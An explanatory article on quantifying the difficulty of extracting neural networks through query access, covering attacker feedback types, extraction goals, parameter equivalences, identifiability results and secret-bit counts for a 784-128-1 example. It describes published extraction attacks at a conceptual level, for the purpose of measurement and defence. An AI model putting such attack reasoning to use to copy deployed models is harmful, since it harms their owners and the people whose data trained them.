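# Measuring how hard a neural network is to extract: secret-bit counts and indistinguishability

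## What has to be measured when a network is attacked through its outputs

A model extraction attack copies a neural network by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. The network under attack is the victim network, $f$, and the attacker's resulting network is the copy, $g$. Any company that sells predictions over the internet runs this risk, since every paying customer can send inputs and keep the outputs. The problem goes back to 1991, and Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, date its arrival in cryptography to 2020.

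Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) give two reasons for owners to keep their networks secret in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. The networks are expensive to produce, and an outsider with a copy can use it to prepare attacks on the original or on the privacy of the people whose data it was trained on. An owner who relies on this secrecy will want to know how hard the network is to extract, preferably as a number. Several measures exist, and they capture different things.

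### A small network

A fully connected neural network, the simplest kind, is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers $x$ and computes $Ax + b$, where the table $A$ holds the layer's weights and the list $b$ holds its biases. Between layers, a fixed function acts on each number separately. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is $\max(z, 0)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network's architecture is the number of layers and their widths. Its parameters, written $\theta$, are the weights and biases that training produced.

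Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, attacked a number of such networks, among them one with the architecture 784-128-1, trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. It makes a convenient running example. The 784 inputs are the pixels of a 28-by-28 image, the 128 are hidden neurons, and the output is a single number:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{128} a_i \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i) + c$$

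Here $w_i$ is the list of 784 weights leading into neuron $i$, $b_i$ is its bias, $a_i$ is the one weight leading out of it, and $c$ is the bias of the output. The number of hidden neurons, $n$, is 128. Carlini and colleagues give the number of parameters, $m$, as 100,480, which counts only the weights (784 × 128 + 128). Including the 129 biases would raise it by about 0.13%, but later papers have kept the lower figure.

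On a given input $x$, hidden neuron $i$ is active if $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ is positive, and it then passes that number on. Otherwise it is inactive and passes on zero, so its weights don't affect the output. As long as no neuron switches between active and inactive, $f$ is a linear function plus a constant, and its slope is the sum of $a_i w_i$ over the active neurons. Where neuron $i$ switches, the slope jumps by $a_i w_i$, which depends only on that neuron. The outputs therefore contain information about individual parameters. Carlini and colleagues base their whole attack on this property and concede that an activation function without linear pieces would prevent it.

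### What the attacker can see

Oracle access means that the attacker can only send inputs to the victim and see its outputs. The attacker can choose any inputs, so in the running example any list of 784 real numbers will do, whether or not it looks like a digit. The definition excludes timing, power consumption and other physical traces, though these matter in practice. Jagielski and colleagues cite a team that recovered networks of more or less arbitrary depth by monitoring a microprocessor's power use. A measure of difficulty under oracle access therefore covers only one way of recovering the parameters.

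Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five kinds of feedback, in increasing order of detail: the hard label (the name of the top class alone), the label with its confidence score, the labels and scores of the top $k$ classes, the scores of all classes, and the raw output (the real numbers the network computes before any processing). Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, compare the raw output to a complete encrypted message, of which the other four kinds reveal only some properties.

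When the network has a single output, as in the running example, the five kinds reduce to two. The usual confidence score for such a network is a sigmoid, which maps $f(x)$ into the range from 0 to 1. Anyone can invert it to recover $f(x)$, apart from rounding error. So the attacker sees either $f(x)$, a 64-bit number, or one bit recording whether $f(x)$ is greater than zero.

A claim that a network is hard to extract should state its date as well as the kind of feedback the attacker receives, because new attacks can make it outdated. Reducing the output from 64 bits to one once looked like a defence, and Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that returning only the label would easily break their attack. That was true of their attack, but in 2024 Chen and colleagues presented another that needs only labels. For top-$k$ scores, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic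 Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, found no earlier parameter-recovery attack in the literature and presented one for networks whose neurons scale negative numbers down instead of zeroing them.

Most of this work assumes that the attacker already knows the architecture, but hiding it would do little to protect the network in the running example. According to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026), Daniely and Granot proved in 2023 that an attacker can recover a functionally equivalent copy of any ReLU network with one hidden layer without knowing its architecture. Liu and colleagues consider the question of unknown architecture settled for fully connected networks in general, and extend the recovery to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

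### The comparison with a cipher

A block cipher uses a public rule and a secret key to encrypt a block of data. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks inputs, called plaintexts, sees the encrypted results, and uses them to pick further inputs. If the cipher is good, no attacker with realistic computing power can recover the key this way, however cleverly they choose the inputs. Carlini and colleagues observe that model extraction has the same form. The architecture corresponds to the public rule, $\theta$ to the key, the image to the plaintext, and $f(x)$ to the encrypted result.

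Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand chosen-plaintext attacks, even though that was their aim the whole time. People who train neural networks aim at accuracy, so Carlini and colleagues argue that it would be very surprising if the networks turned out to be resistant by accident. This argument from analogy leaves open which networks are weak and by how much, but it suggests questions that cryptographers have established methods for answering: how long the key is, how much work the best known attack needs, and whether an outsider can tell the cipher from a random function. Chen and colleagues applied the question of key length literally in 2024, when they counted every parameter as 64 bits of secret key.

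Carlini and colleagues themselves name three places where the analogy gives way, and each makes trouble for measurement.

Measuring an attack requires a criterion for success. Cryptographers consider a cipher broken once someone can distinguish its outputs from those of a random function, even without learning any of the key. By that standard, every ReLU network of ordinary size is broken from the start, because three inputs close together on a line will usually give three outputs on a line, which a random function would almost never do. The definition of a pseudorandom function, which no efficient attacker can distinguish from a random one, therefore has to be changed before it can apply to trained networks. Carlini and colleagues count only total breaks, in which the attacker learns at least some of the actual parameters. This criterion can miss harmful attacks, since a copy with very different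 parameters from the original may still do all the damage the attacker wanted.

The running example also takes in 784 numbers and outputs only one, which makes it more like a message authentication code than a cipher. Such a code uses a key to compute a short tag from a long message so that the receiver can detect tampering. It fails if an attacker can find a second message with the same tag, whereas a digit classifier is supposed to give much the same answer for thousands of different sevens. This makes it easy for a copy to agree with the victim, and the two networks can agree on nearly every image anyone tries while having little in common internally.

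Carlini and colleagues consider arithmetic the largest practical difference between extracting a network and recovering a secret key. A guess at a key's bits is either right or wrong, but a network's parameters are real numbers, which computers store with rounding and an attacker recovers to within some error. Errors in one layer also cause further errors in later layers. Extraction is therefore a matter of degree, and any definition of success has to include a tolerance.

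### What the attacker wants

The acceptable tolerance depends on the attacker's purpose. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft, where the attacker wants to use the network without paying, from reconnaissance, where the attacker wants a copy to use in preparing another attack. They order the possible goals from most to least demanding.

Exact extraction requires a copy with the same architecture and parameters as the victim. Jagielski and colleagues include it as a straw man. Many parameter settings compute the same function, and no number of outputs can reveal which one the owner uses. An exact copy would give the attacker the architecture as well as the parameters, and Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) note in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* that a novel architecture can be worth stealing for use on other tasks.

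Functional equivalence requires that $g(x) = f(x)$ for every input $x$, even if the two networks' parameters differ. Jagielski and colleagues call it the hardest goal achievable using only input-output pairs. An attacker who achieves it can examine the copy freely and treat the results as facts about the victim. For example, the attacker can inspect the copy's hidden layers for attributes of the input that no one intended the network to learn.

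Fidelity requires the copy to resemble the victim only on inputs that matter. The attacker chooses a distribution $D$ of inputs and a test of similarity, and tries to make the copy pass the test as often as possible on inputs drawn from $D$. The test is usually whether the two top labels agree, so fidelity is the probability that $f$ and $g$ give the same label. An attacker can use a high-fidelity copy for reconnaissance, searching it offline for adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that cause a wrong answer, and expecting many of them to fool the victim as well. The copy also helps the attacker work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

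Task accuracy is the probability, over pairs $(x, y)$ of an input and its true label, that the copy labels $x$ as $y$. The definition does not involve the victim model. The thief's goal is high task accuracy. Oliynyk and colleagues mention that a working copy removes restrictions such as daily caps and fees. A more recent survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), lists a more serious possibility, that the attacker can fine-tune the copy, outside the original system's access controls, for harmful purposes.

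A functionally equivalent copy has perfect fidelity on every distribution and the same accuracy as the victim. But a copy can have high accuracy or high fidelity without being functionally equivalent, and the two measures can conflict. Suppose the victim labels 95 percent of images correctly. A copy that labels all of them correctly is a better classifier, but it agrees with the victim on only 95 percent because it doesn't reproduce the victim's mistakes. That copy would suit a thief who wants a good classifier, but not an attacker who plans to exploit those mistakes.

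### Three quantities and four tests

Discussions of how hard a network is to extract tend to conflate three things. The size of the secret depends only on how many unknown numbers the victim contains and how many bits each has. The resources an attack needs include at least queries and computing time, and depend on the victim, the method and the attacker's access. The quality of the copy is a relation between $f$ and $g$.

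On the running example, Carlini and colleagues report about 3 million queries for their own attack and about 1.2 million for the earlier one by Jagielski and colleagues. But the bound on the worst error of the copy is about 34 for the earlier attack and below one ten-millionth for the newer one, although the secret was the same size in both cases. In their 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues separate an attack's effectiveness (the quality of what it yields) from its efficiency. They also recommend dividing queries by the number of parameters, so that attacks on networks of different sizes can be compared. This helps, but it treats every parameter as equally hard to extract.

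Four conditions seem necessary before anyone should rely on a metric built on any of these quantities.

*The measure should not change when the same function is written with other parameters.* Doubling all the weights and the bias leading into one hidden neuron and halving the weight leading out of it leaves every output unchanged. No attacker can tell the two versions apart, so neither can be harder to extract. Yet this rescaling changes the plain difference between the victim's parameters and the copy's, which Oliynyk and colleagues describe as the most common measure for attacks on exact properties. Carlini and colleagues match up the neurons of the two networks and rescale them before subtracting.

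*A measure of extraction difficulty should rank harder targets above easier ones.* Parameter counts can fail to do this. A 784-128-1 network whose 128 outgoing weights are all zero has as many parameters as the running example, but it returns the constant $c$ on every input. An attacker who records one raw output already has a functionally equivalent copy, though becoming confident of that would take more queries. Query counts have a related defect, since, as Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) object in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, the absolute number of queries doesn't account for the complexity of the target or its task.

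A measurement should state the attacker's access and query budget. With unlimited queries, an attacker could submit every possible image and record all of the network's answers, so there would be no point in asking how hard the network is to extract. Results also can't be compared unless the attacker's access is stated. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted 47 papers on stealing image classifiers by what each assumed the attacker knew about the training data, the outputs and the architecture. They distinguished 24 combinations of assumptions and argue that only attacks within the same combination can be compared fairly. No combination contained more than 11 papers, and a quarter contained none. They also warn against confusing the budget, which is the maximum number of queries an experiment allowed, with the number the attack needed, which may be much smaller.

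The measure should match the harm the owner fears. An owner who fears evasion needs to know how the copy behaves on altered images, and its accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to that. An owner who fears lost sales needs to know the copy's accuracy on ordinary images, but most of the cryptographic work is about how well an attack recovers parameters, which a competitor may not need. Jagielski and colleagues trained a copy of a classifier for photographs of house numbers with 250 queries and a large stock of unlabelled images. The copy was right on 95.8 percent of the test set, against 97.4 percent for the victim, though the attack had not recovered any of the victim's weights.

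## Deciding which networks count as the same

Suppose two parameter settings, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, compute the same function $f$, and the attacker has only oracle access. The attacker's first input gets the same answer from both. If the attacker uses that answer to choose a second input, that input and its answer are also the same in both cases, and so on to the end of the attack. The attacker therefore can't use the answers to tell $\theta$ from $\theta'$, and can at most recover the set of all parameter settings that compute $f$.

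Before comparing a copy with the victim, or counting what an attacker has yet to find, an assessor needs to know which networks count as the same as the victim. For ReLU networks, these always include any network produced by scaling or permuting the victim's neurons.

### Scaling and permutation

Multiplying a number by a positive $\lambda$ does not change its sign, so $\max(0, \lambda z) = \lambda \max(0, z)$. For a hidden neuron with incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and outgoing weight $a$, this gives

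$$\frac{a}{\lambda}\max(0,\; \lambda w\cdot x + \lambda b) = a\max(0,\; w\cdot x + b)$$

The owner can therefore multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any $\lambda > 0$, divide its outgoing weights by $\lambda$, and leave $f$ unchanged. A negative $\lambda$ would not work, because it would make the neuron active exactly where it was inactive. Each hidden neuron can have its own $\lambda$, so the running example has 128 such continuous freedoms, and each leaves the attacker one fewer number to find.

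Permuting the hidden neurons also leaves the output unchanged, because the output is a sum of their contributions and the order of a sum doesn't matter. In a deeper network, moving a neuron within its layer means moving its row of incoming weights, its bias, and the matching column in the next layer's weight table. The 128 neurons of the running example can be ordered in more than $10^{215}$ ways.

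A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to check by hand:

$$f(x) = 2\max(0,\; 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5) - \max(0,\; -6x_1 + 8x_2 + 10) + 1$$

At $x = (1, 2)$ the two neurons pass on 6 and 20, and the output is $12 - 20 + 1 = -7$. Now multiply the first neuron's incoming weights and bias by 4, halve the second neuron's, adjust the outgoing weights to compensate, and write the neurons in the opposite order:

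$$g(x) = -2\max(0,\; -3x_1 + 4x_2 + 5) + 0.5\max(0,\; 12x_1 + 16x_2 - 20) + 1$$

At $(1, 2)$ the neurons now output 10 and 24, and the network's output is again $-20 + 12 + 1 = -7$. The two formulas also agree at every other input. But the biases of the second neurons differ by 30 when the parameters are compared position by position.

### A standard form

To compare parameters fairly, the assessor first has to fix the scale and order of the neurons. To fix the scale, the assessor can divide each neuron's incoming weights and bias by the length of its list of incoming weights, $\|w\| = \sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \cdots}$, and multiply its outgoing weight by the same number, so that every list of incoming weights has length 1. Sorting the neurons, for instance by their first incoming weight, fixes the order. In the example, the original lengths are 5 and 10 for $f$, and 5 and 20 for $g$.

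| | Incoming weights | Bias | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$, first neuron | (3, 4) | −5 | 2 |
| $f$, second neuron | (−6, 8) | 10 | −1 |
| $g$, first neuron | (−3, 4) | 5 | −2 |
| $g$, second neuron | (12, 16) | −20 | 0.5 |
| Standard form of both, first neuron | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 | −10 |
| Standard form of both, second neuron | (0.6, 0.8) | −1 | 10 |

In a deeper network, the assessor has to start with the layer nearest the input, because rescaling a neuron changes the weights that enter the next layer.

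Sorting works well for exact parameters but less well for recovered ones. If the first weights of two neurons differ by less than the attacker's error, sorting may order the neurons differently in the victim and the copy. Pairing each neuron with its closest counterpart avoids this. The normalisation also affects how much a parameter error changes the output. An error of 0.001 in a standardised bias shifts the output by 0.01 if the outgoing weight is 10, but by 0.001 if it is 1.

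Two networks with the same standard form compute the same function. The converse holds only if scaling and permutation are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function. Whether they are depends on what the attacker sees, the activation function and the particular network.

### One more scale under hard labels

Under hard labels, the attacker sees only whether $f(x)$ is above zero. Multiplying all the outgoing weights and the output bias by a positive constant $r$ multiplies $f(x)$ by $r$ without changing any label. With $r = 3$, the small network gives −21 at $(1, 2)$ instead of −7, so the label is the same, but an attacker who saw confidence scores could tell the two networks apart.

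Chen and colleagues therefore widened the definition of functional equivalence for their 2024 hard-label attack, counting a copy as equivalent if there is a fixed $r > 0$ such that $g(x) = r f(x)$ for every $x$. They argue that such a copy is a perfect substitute for anyone who wants to study the victim. The attacker also no longer has to guess the 64 bits of $r$. To match this definition, the standard form needs one more step, such as dividing the outgoing weights and the output bias by the absolute value of the first outgoing weight. In the example, this changes −10, 10 and 1 to −1, 1 and 0.1.

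Even under this wider definition, labels may not be enough to identify a network. For example, the single-input networks $\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$ and $2\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$ are both positive exactly when $x$ is positive, so all their labels agree, but no constant turns one into the other. An attacker can learn from labels only where the decision boundary is, meaning the inputs where $f(x) = 0$. In this example, the boundary is the single point $x = 0$. With more inputs, the boundary generally bends wherever it crosses inputs at which a neuron switches on or off. These bends contain information about the weights, but a neuron that doesn't switch anywhere along the boundary produces no bend.

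### Other activation functions

Scaling depends on the shape of ReLU. The function tanh, an older choice that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, does not allow scaling, because $\tanh(2 \times 0.5)$ is about 0.76 while $2\tanh(0.5)$ is about 0.92. But $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, so the owner can reverse the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight together without changing the network's output. Each neuron then has two equivalent versions. If the running example used tanh, its 128 neurons would allow $2^{128}$ choices of sign for each ordering of the neurons, and none of its 100,609 weights and biases would be free to vary continuously.

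A PReLU (parametric ReLU) neuron leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a positive slope $s$, learned separately for each neuron. Positive scaling works as it does for ReLU. The owner can also reverse the signs of $w$ and $b$ without changing the neuron's contribution, by replacing $s$ with $1/s$ and $a$ with $-sa$. For example, take $s = 0.25$ and $a = 2$, and let $z$ be the input to the activation function. For $z = 3$, the original neuron contributes 6. The reversed neuron receives −3 and multiplies it by its slope of 4 and its outgoing weight of −0.5, also giving 6. For $z = -4$, both versions contribute −2. This reversal does not work for ReLU, because $s = 0$ and $1/s$ does not exist.

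Chen and colleagues (2025) assumed that slopes in PReLU networks lie between 0 and 1, citing evidence that almost all trained slopes do. This assumption also excludes the reversed neurons, since $1/s$ is above 1 when $s$ is between 0 and 1. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the restriction in *Breaking Slope and Structure Restrictions*, using a new equivalence they call flip-and-scaling. Once slopes above 1 are allowed, a standard form for PReLU needs a further convention, such as always choosing the version with the smaller slope.

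### When there are no other freedoms

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, a short geometric argument settles most cases. The slope of $f$ changes only where a neuron switches. Neuron $i$ switches at the surface $w_i \cdot x + b_i = 0$, which is a line if there are two inputs and a hyperplane if there are more. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that the slope changes across such a surface by the sum of $a_i\|w_i\|$ over the neurons that switch there. If every neuron has its own surface and a non-zero outgoing weight, any other network with the same function and the same number of neurons must have exactly one neuron for each surface. That neuron's incoming weights and bias must be a multiple of the victim's, and the change in slope fixes its outgoing weight.

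The multiple could still be negative, which would make the neuron active on the other side of its surface. Since $\max(0, z) = z + \max(0, -z)$, reversing the signs of $w_i$ and $b_i$ while keeping $a_i$ subtracts $a_i(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$ from the output. A group of neurons can therefore be reversed together without changing the function if their $a_i w_i$ sum to zero and the output bias is adjusted to offset any remaining constant. In the running example, this would require a weighted sum of some of the 128 incoming weight vectors to be zero. For almost every choice of 128 vectors with 784 entries each, no such sum exists, so scaling and permutation are the only freedoms.

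Cancellation is easy to arrange when a network has few inputs. For example, $\max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 1)$ computes the same function as $1 + \max(0, -x) - \max(0, 1 - x)$, though their standard forms differ. Grillo and Montúfar credit Petzka and co-authors (2020) and Ramakrishnan (2026) with a complete list of the ways to change the parameters of a network with one hidden layer without changing its function.

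In 1992 Sussmann studied when two tanh networks with one hidden layer and one output compute the same function. He called a network irreducible if no hidden neuron is constant or has no effect on the output, and no two hidden neurons are equal up to sign. *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (2020) recounts his proof that a network is irreducible exactly when it is minimal, meaning that no network with fewer hidden neurons computes the same function. Two minimal networks that compute the same function can differ only in the order and signs of their hidden neurons.

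In 1994, Fefferman extended identification to tanh networks with several hidden layers, which *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) describes as the first result of its kind. Under his conditions, the function a network computes determines its architecture and parameters, up to reordering neurons and flipping signs. *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) says he chose these conditions to cover typical networks and make his proof work, and that he asked others to find weaker ones. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* presents a full answer to that request for tanh networks.

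Deep ReLU networks are harder to analyse because a neuron in the second hidden layer receives a piecewise linear function of the input, so the surface on which it switches on or off can bend. It bends where it crosses the surface of a first-layer neuron, because that neuron starts or stops contributing there, and the angle depends on the weight between the two neurons. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Kording, 2019) uses this geometry to prove a theorem with three conditions, which *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) summarises. The bent surfaces must intersect in the typical way, without extra coincidences. Every change in which neurons are active must also change the network's linear formula, at least near the crossings that matter. For each pair of neurons in adjacent layers, the two surfaces must meet. If a network satisfies all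 three conditions, scaling and permutation are the only freedoms left in its parameters, and the 2019 paper gives an algorithm that recovers the parameters up to those.

Other theorems identify architectures that have at least one network whose only equivalents come from scaling and permutation. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, constructed such a network for every architecture whose layers never get wider from input to output and whose input and hidden layers each have at least two neurons. Grigsby and colleagues did the same for architectures whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. Grillo and Montúfar then extended the result to every architecture whose input and hidden layers each have at least two neurons.

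These results guarantee only that an architecture has some region of parameter space, with positive volume, in which scaling and permutation are the only parameter changes that leave the network's function unchanged. A trained network may lie outside that region. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) is closer to what an assessor needs because it considers two given networks with the same layer widths. If they satisfy certain geometric conditions and agree on a stated domain, which need not be the whole input space, their parameters match up to scaling and permutation. The assessor still has to check the conditions, and Grigsby and colleagues consider it computationally impractical to rule out other function-preserving changes directly from the geometry.

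### Dead neurons, duplicates and hidden symmetries

A neuron is dead if it is inactive on every input that the attacker can send. With unrestricted inputs, a hidden neuron in the running example can be dead only if all its incoming weights are zero, because otherwise it is active on half of the input space. But if a service accepts only pixel values between 0 and 1, a neuron whose incoming weights and bias are all negative is never active. Its outgoing weight can then take any value, and its 785 incoming parameters can change a little, without affecting the outputs. Restricting the inputs therefore hides the exact values of these parameters from the attacker, but the service does not need those values to produce its outputs.

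Dead neurons occur in deeper layers even with unrestricted inputs, because ReLU layers output only zero or positive numbers. If a neuron receives five such numbers and its weights and bias have random signs, there is a 1 in 64 chance that all five weights and the bias are negative, which makes the neuron dead.

Two neurons are duplicates if they have the same incoming weights and bias. If their outgoing weights are 2 and 3, the function depends only on the sum, 5, so the owner could also split it as 1 and 4 or as −10 and 15. An attacker will find a single neuron with an outgoing weight of 5. The attacker's smaller network is functionally equivalent to the victim, although scaling and permuting neurons can't turn one into the other.

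Grigsby and colleagues use the name hidden symmetry for any freedom beyond scaling and permutation. Besides dead neurons, they describe three ways for one to arise:

- Two neurons in consecutive layers are never active on the same input, so the weight between them has no effect.
- A later layer sets to zero the only region in which some earlier parameters made a difference.
- The outputs of a layer lie in a flat subspace, so that a neuron in the next layer can tilt its weights in the missing directions without changing anything.

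To estimate how common such freedoms are, they measured the functional dimension, which is the number of independent ways in which small changes to the parameters can change the function. They computed the gradient of the output with respect to all parameters at many inputs, stacked these gradients as the rows of a matrix, and found its rank. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) gives the example of a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output, which has 7 parameters but a functional dimension of 5 because scaling removes one dimension for each hidden neuron. Grillo and Montúfar proved that the maximum functional dimension is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, if the input and hidden layers have width at least two. For the running example, with biases included, the maximum is 100,609 − 128 = 100,481.

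Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random parameter settings for each of several architectures. Each architecture had one output, and its input and hidden layers shared a width of 5, 10 or 15. With three hidden layers, 25, 48 and 66 percent of the networks reached the maximum at widths 5, 10 and 15 respectively. With five hidden layers, only 1, 3 and 5 percent did. They suggest that greater depth makes it more likely that neurons die or that later layers erase the effects of earlier ones, while surfaces in higher dimensions are more likely to intersect. But in a second experiment, with the input fixed at five numbers, widening only the hidden layers slightly lowered the share of networks that reached the maximum.

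The true shares could be somewhat higher, since a finite sample of inputs can only underestimate the rank, though Grigsby and colleagues report that the number of sample points did not affect their conclusions. They tested only tiny, untrained networks and left the effect of training to future work, so the percentages are poor estimates for any deployed network, which is a more serious limit. Even so, the results show that someone assessing a deep network shouldn't assume that scaling and permutation are the only ways to change its parameters without changing its function.

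Functional dimension also misses some hidden symmetries. The network $\max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 1)$ has the maximum functional dimension of 5, yet it computes the same function as $1 + \max(0, -x) - \max(0, 1 - x)$, in which both neurons are reversed. No series of small function-preserving changes leads from one network to the other, so a measurement based on gradients at one of them cannot detect the symmetry.

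In Sussmann's tanh networks, every hidden symmetry comes from a spare neuron, so removing the spare neurons removes the hidden symmetries. Grillo and Montúfar proved that this fails for deep ReLU networks. They constructed a region of parameter settings in which no smaller network of the same depth computes the same function, but the parameters can still vary continuously without changing that function, in ways that scaling does not explain.

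### Networks with different architectures

A copy can be functionally equivalent to the victim without having the same shape. The owner can add a neuron with an outgoing weight of zero without changing the function. The owner can also add a ReLU layer that copies each output of the previous ReLU layer, since those outputs are never negative and pass through unchanged. In this way, a 784-128-128-1 network can compute the running example exactly, with 16,512 additional parameters.

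An attack can reveal extra width. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, the attacker tries different widths for each hidden layer. If a guess is k neurons too wide, the recovered weight lists of the next layer end in exactly k zeros. The attacker can then discard the extra neurons and find the width that the function needs.

Convolutional networks are a less artificial example. A convolutional layer slides a small table of weights, the kernel, across an image. Liu and colleagues write such a layer as a fully connected one in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat the kernel's entries. With a 3-by-3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time across a 28-by-28 image and stays inside its edges, the equivalent layer has 676 neurons and 529,984 weights, all determined by nine numbers. The two layers compute the same function, but an attacker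 who knows that the layer is convolutional has far fewer unknowns to find than one who treats it as fully connected.

How much two networks can differ in shape and still compute the same function depends on the activation function. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) shows that two irreducible tanh networks with one hidden layer must have the same width if they compute the same function. The proof flips signs so that matching neurons line up, then subtracts one network from the other. Any unmatched neuron would remain with a non-zero coefficient, and distinct tanh neurons cannot cancel one another, so the difference would not be zero. For ReLU networks, Grillo and Montúfar prove that most architectures have a region of parameter settings whose functions no shallower network can compute, however wide it is, unless the shallower network's parameters satisfy some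 exceptional coincidence.

### Equivalence in computer arithmetic

The discussion so far treats parameters as real numbers, as Carlini and colleagues do in the idealised version of their attack, but computers round. A 64-bit floating-point number consists of a sign, a fraction and the exponent of a power of two, so multiplying it by a power of two changes only the exponent. If the owner doubles a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halves its outgoing weight, every rounding step goes the same way as before and the output is identical to the last bit, unless some number becomes too large or too small for the format.

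Scaling by other factors generally changes the last digits of the output. Take a neuron with incoming weight 0.1, bias 0.2, outgoing weight 10 and input 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, $0.1 + 0.2$ is 0.30000000000000004, so the neuron contributes 3.0000000000000004. Scaling by 10 turns the parameters into 1, 2 and 1, and the contribution becomes exactly 3. Permuting neurons can also change the last digits, because the computer rounds after every addition. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6.

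An attacker who sees every bit of the raw output could therefore, in principle, distinguish some networks that are equivalent over the real numbers. The differences are very small, less than two parts in $10^{16}$ for the neuron above. Hardware that changes the order of its additions will produce similar differences between two runs of the same network.

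## Counting the unknown parameters as secret bits

The simplest way to put a number on the difficulty of extraction is to count the parameters as bits of a secret key, as Chen and colleagues did in 2024. If a victim network has $m$ parameters and the computer stores each as a 64-bit number, the key is $64m$ bits long, and an attacker who tried every possible key would have $2^{64m}$ of them to try. Scaling gives the attacker a free choice of one number per hidden neuron, so with $n$ hidden neurons the number of bits left to find is

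$$64(m-n).$$

Chen and colleagues use this secret-bit count to show how large the task is. They calculate the complexity of their attack separately, mainly as a function of the number of neurons, and describe it as much lower than that of exhaustive search. They do not claim that $64(m-n)$ is the security of a network.

### The count for the running example

For the 784-128-1 network, $m$ is 100,480 and $n$ is 128, so the count is $64 \times 100{,}352 = 6{,}422{,}528$ bits. The number of possible keys has about 1.9 million decimal digits.

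Three small corrections together change the total by about 0.01 percent. The order of the 128 neurons doesn't matter to the attacker, which removes $\log_2(128!)$, or about 716 bits. Scaling by a positive number can't change the sign of a neuron's outgoing weight, which adds back one bit per neuron, or 128 bits. Under hard labels, the overall scale of the output doesn't matter either, which removes another 64 bits.

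Mistakes in $m$ can matter more. The figure of 100,480 leaves out the biases, although Carlini and colleagues count biases as parameters. Including them adds 8,256 bits, for a total of 6,430,784. Chen and colleagues do include biases for the networks in their own experiments, and give 1,029 parameters for a 512-2-1 network, which has 1,026 weights and 3 biases.

A larger error affects the network with architecture 10-20-20-1. Both papers give it 420 parameters, but its layers have 200, 400 and 20 weights, or 620 in total. Leaving out the first layer gives 420, though neither paper explains the figure. With 40 hidden neurons, the count is 24,320 bits for $m = 420$ and 37,120 bits for $m = 620$, so the published value understates the bit count by about a third. Recomputing $m$ from the architecture is safer than copying it from a table.

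### Number formats and the two readings of scaling

Both attacks assume the victim computes in 64-bit arithmetic. According to *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025), recent large language models mostly use BF16, a 16-bit format, and some owners round the weights to as few as 4 bits to save memory. Like a 64-bit number, a BF16 number has a sign, an exponent and a fraction, but with 8 exponent bits instead of 11 and 7 fraction bits instead of 52.

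The format also affects how many bits scaling removes. Over the real numbers, an attacker can scale a neuron by any positive factor, so it makes sense to subtract a whole stored number per neuron. In computer arithmetic, only powers of two are sure to leave every output bit unchanged. Scaling by a power of two changes only the exponent, as *LCT* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves for BF16 numbers within the format's normal range. If the attacker must reproduce the outputs to the last bit, scaling therefore removes at most the length of one exponent per neuron, which is 11 bits for a 64-bit number, 8 for BF16 and 2 for the usual 4-bit floating-point format.

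| Format | All bits | Any positive scale free | Only powers of two free (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 6,430,720 | 6,422,528 | 6,429,312 |
| 16-bit (BF16) | 1,607,680 | 1,605,632 | 1,606,656 |
| 4-bit | 401,920 | 401,408 | 401,664 |

The last column is a minimum because scaling can push a weight out of range. The positive values in the 4-bit format run from 0.5 to 6, so if a neuron has incoming weights of both 0.5 and 6, its owner can't double or halve them.

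The interpretation of scaling changes the total number of secret bits by about 0.1 percent, while the number format changes it by a factor of 16. This is awkward for a measure of difficulty, because attacks on ReLU networks work by finding where the neurons switch on and off, and rounding the weights to 16 bits hardly changes those places. A coarser format might help the attacker a little, because once the error in a recovered weight is well below the spacing between neighbouring BF16 values, rounding gives the exact weight.

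### What the count bounds

Exhaustive search gives an upper bound on the computing time an attack needs. The attacker collects enough answers to rule out every network that is not equivalent to the victim, then tries keys offline until one reproduces those answers. The owner wants assurance that no attack is much faster, but a long key can't provide it. For example, if a cipher adds the same million-bit key to every message, an attacker who submits a message of zeros gets the whole key back.

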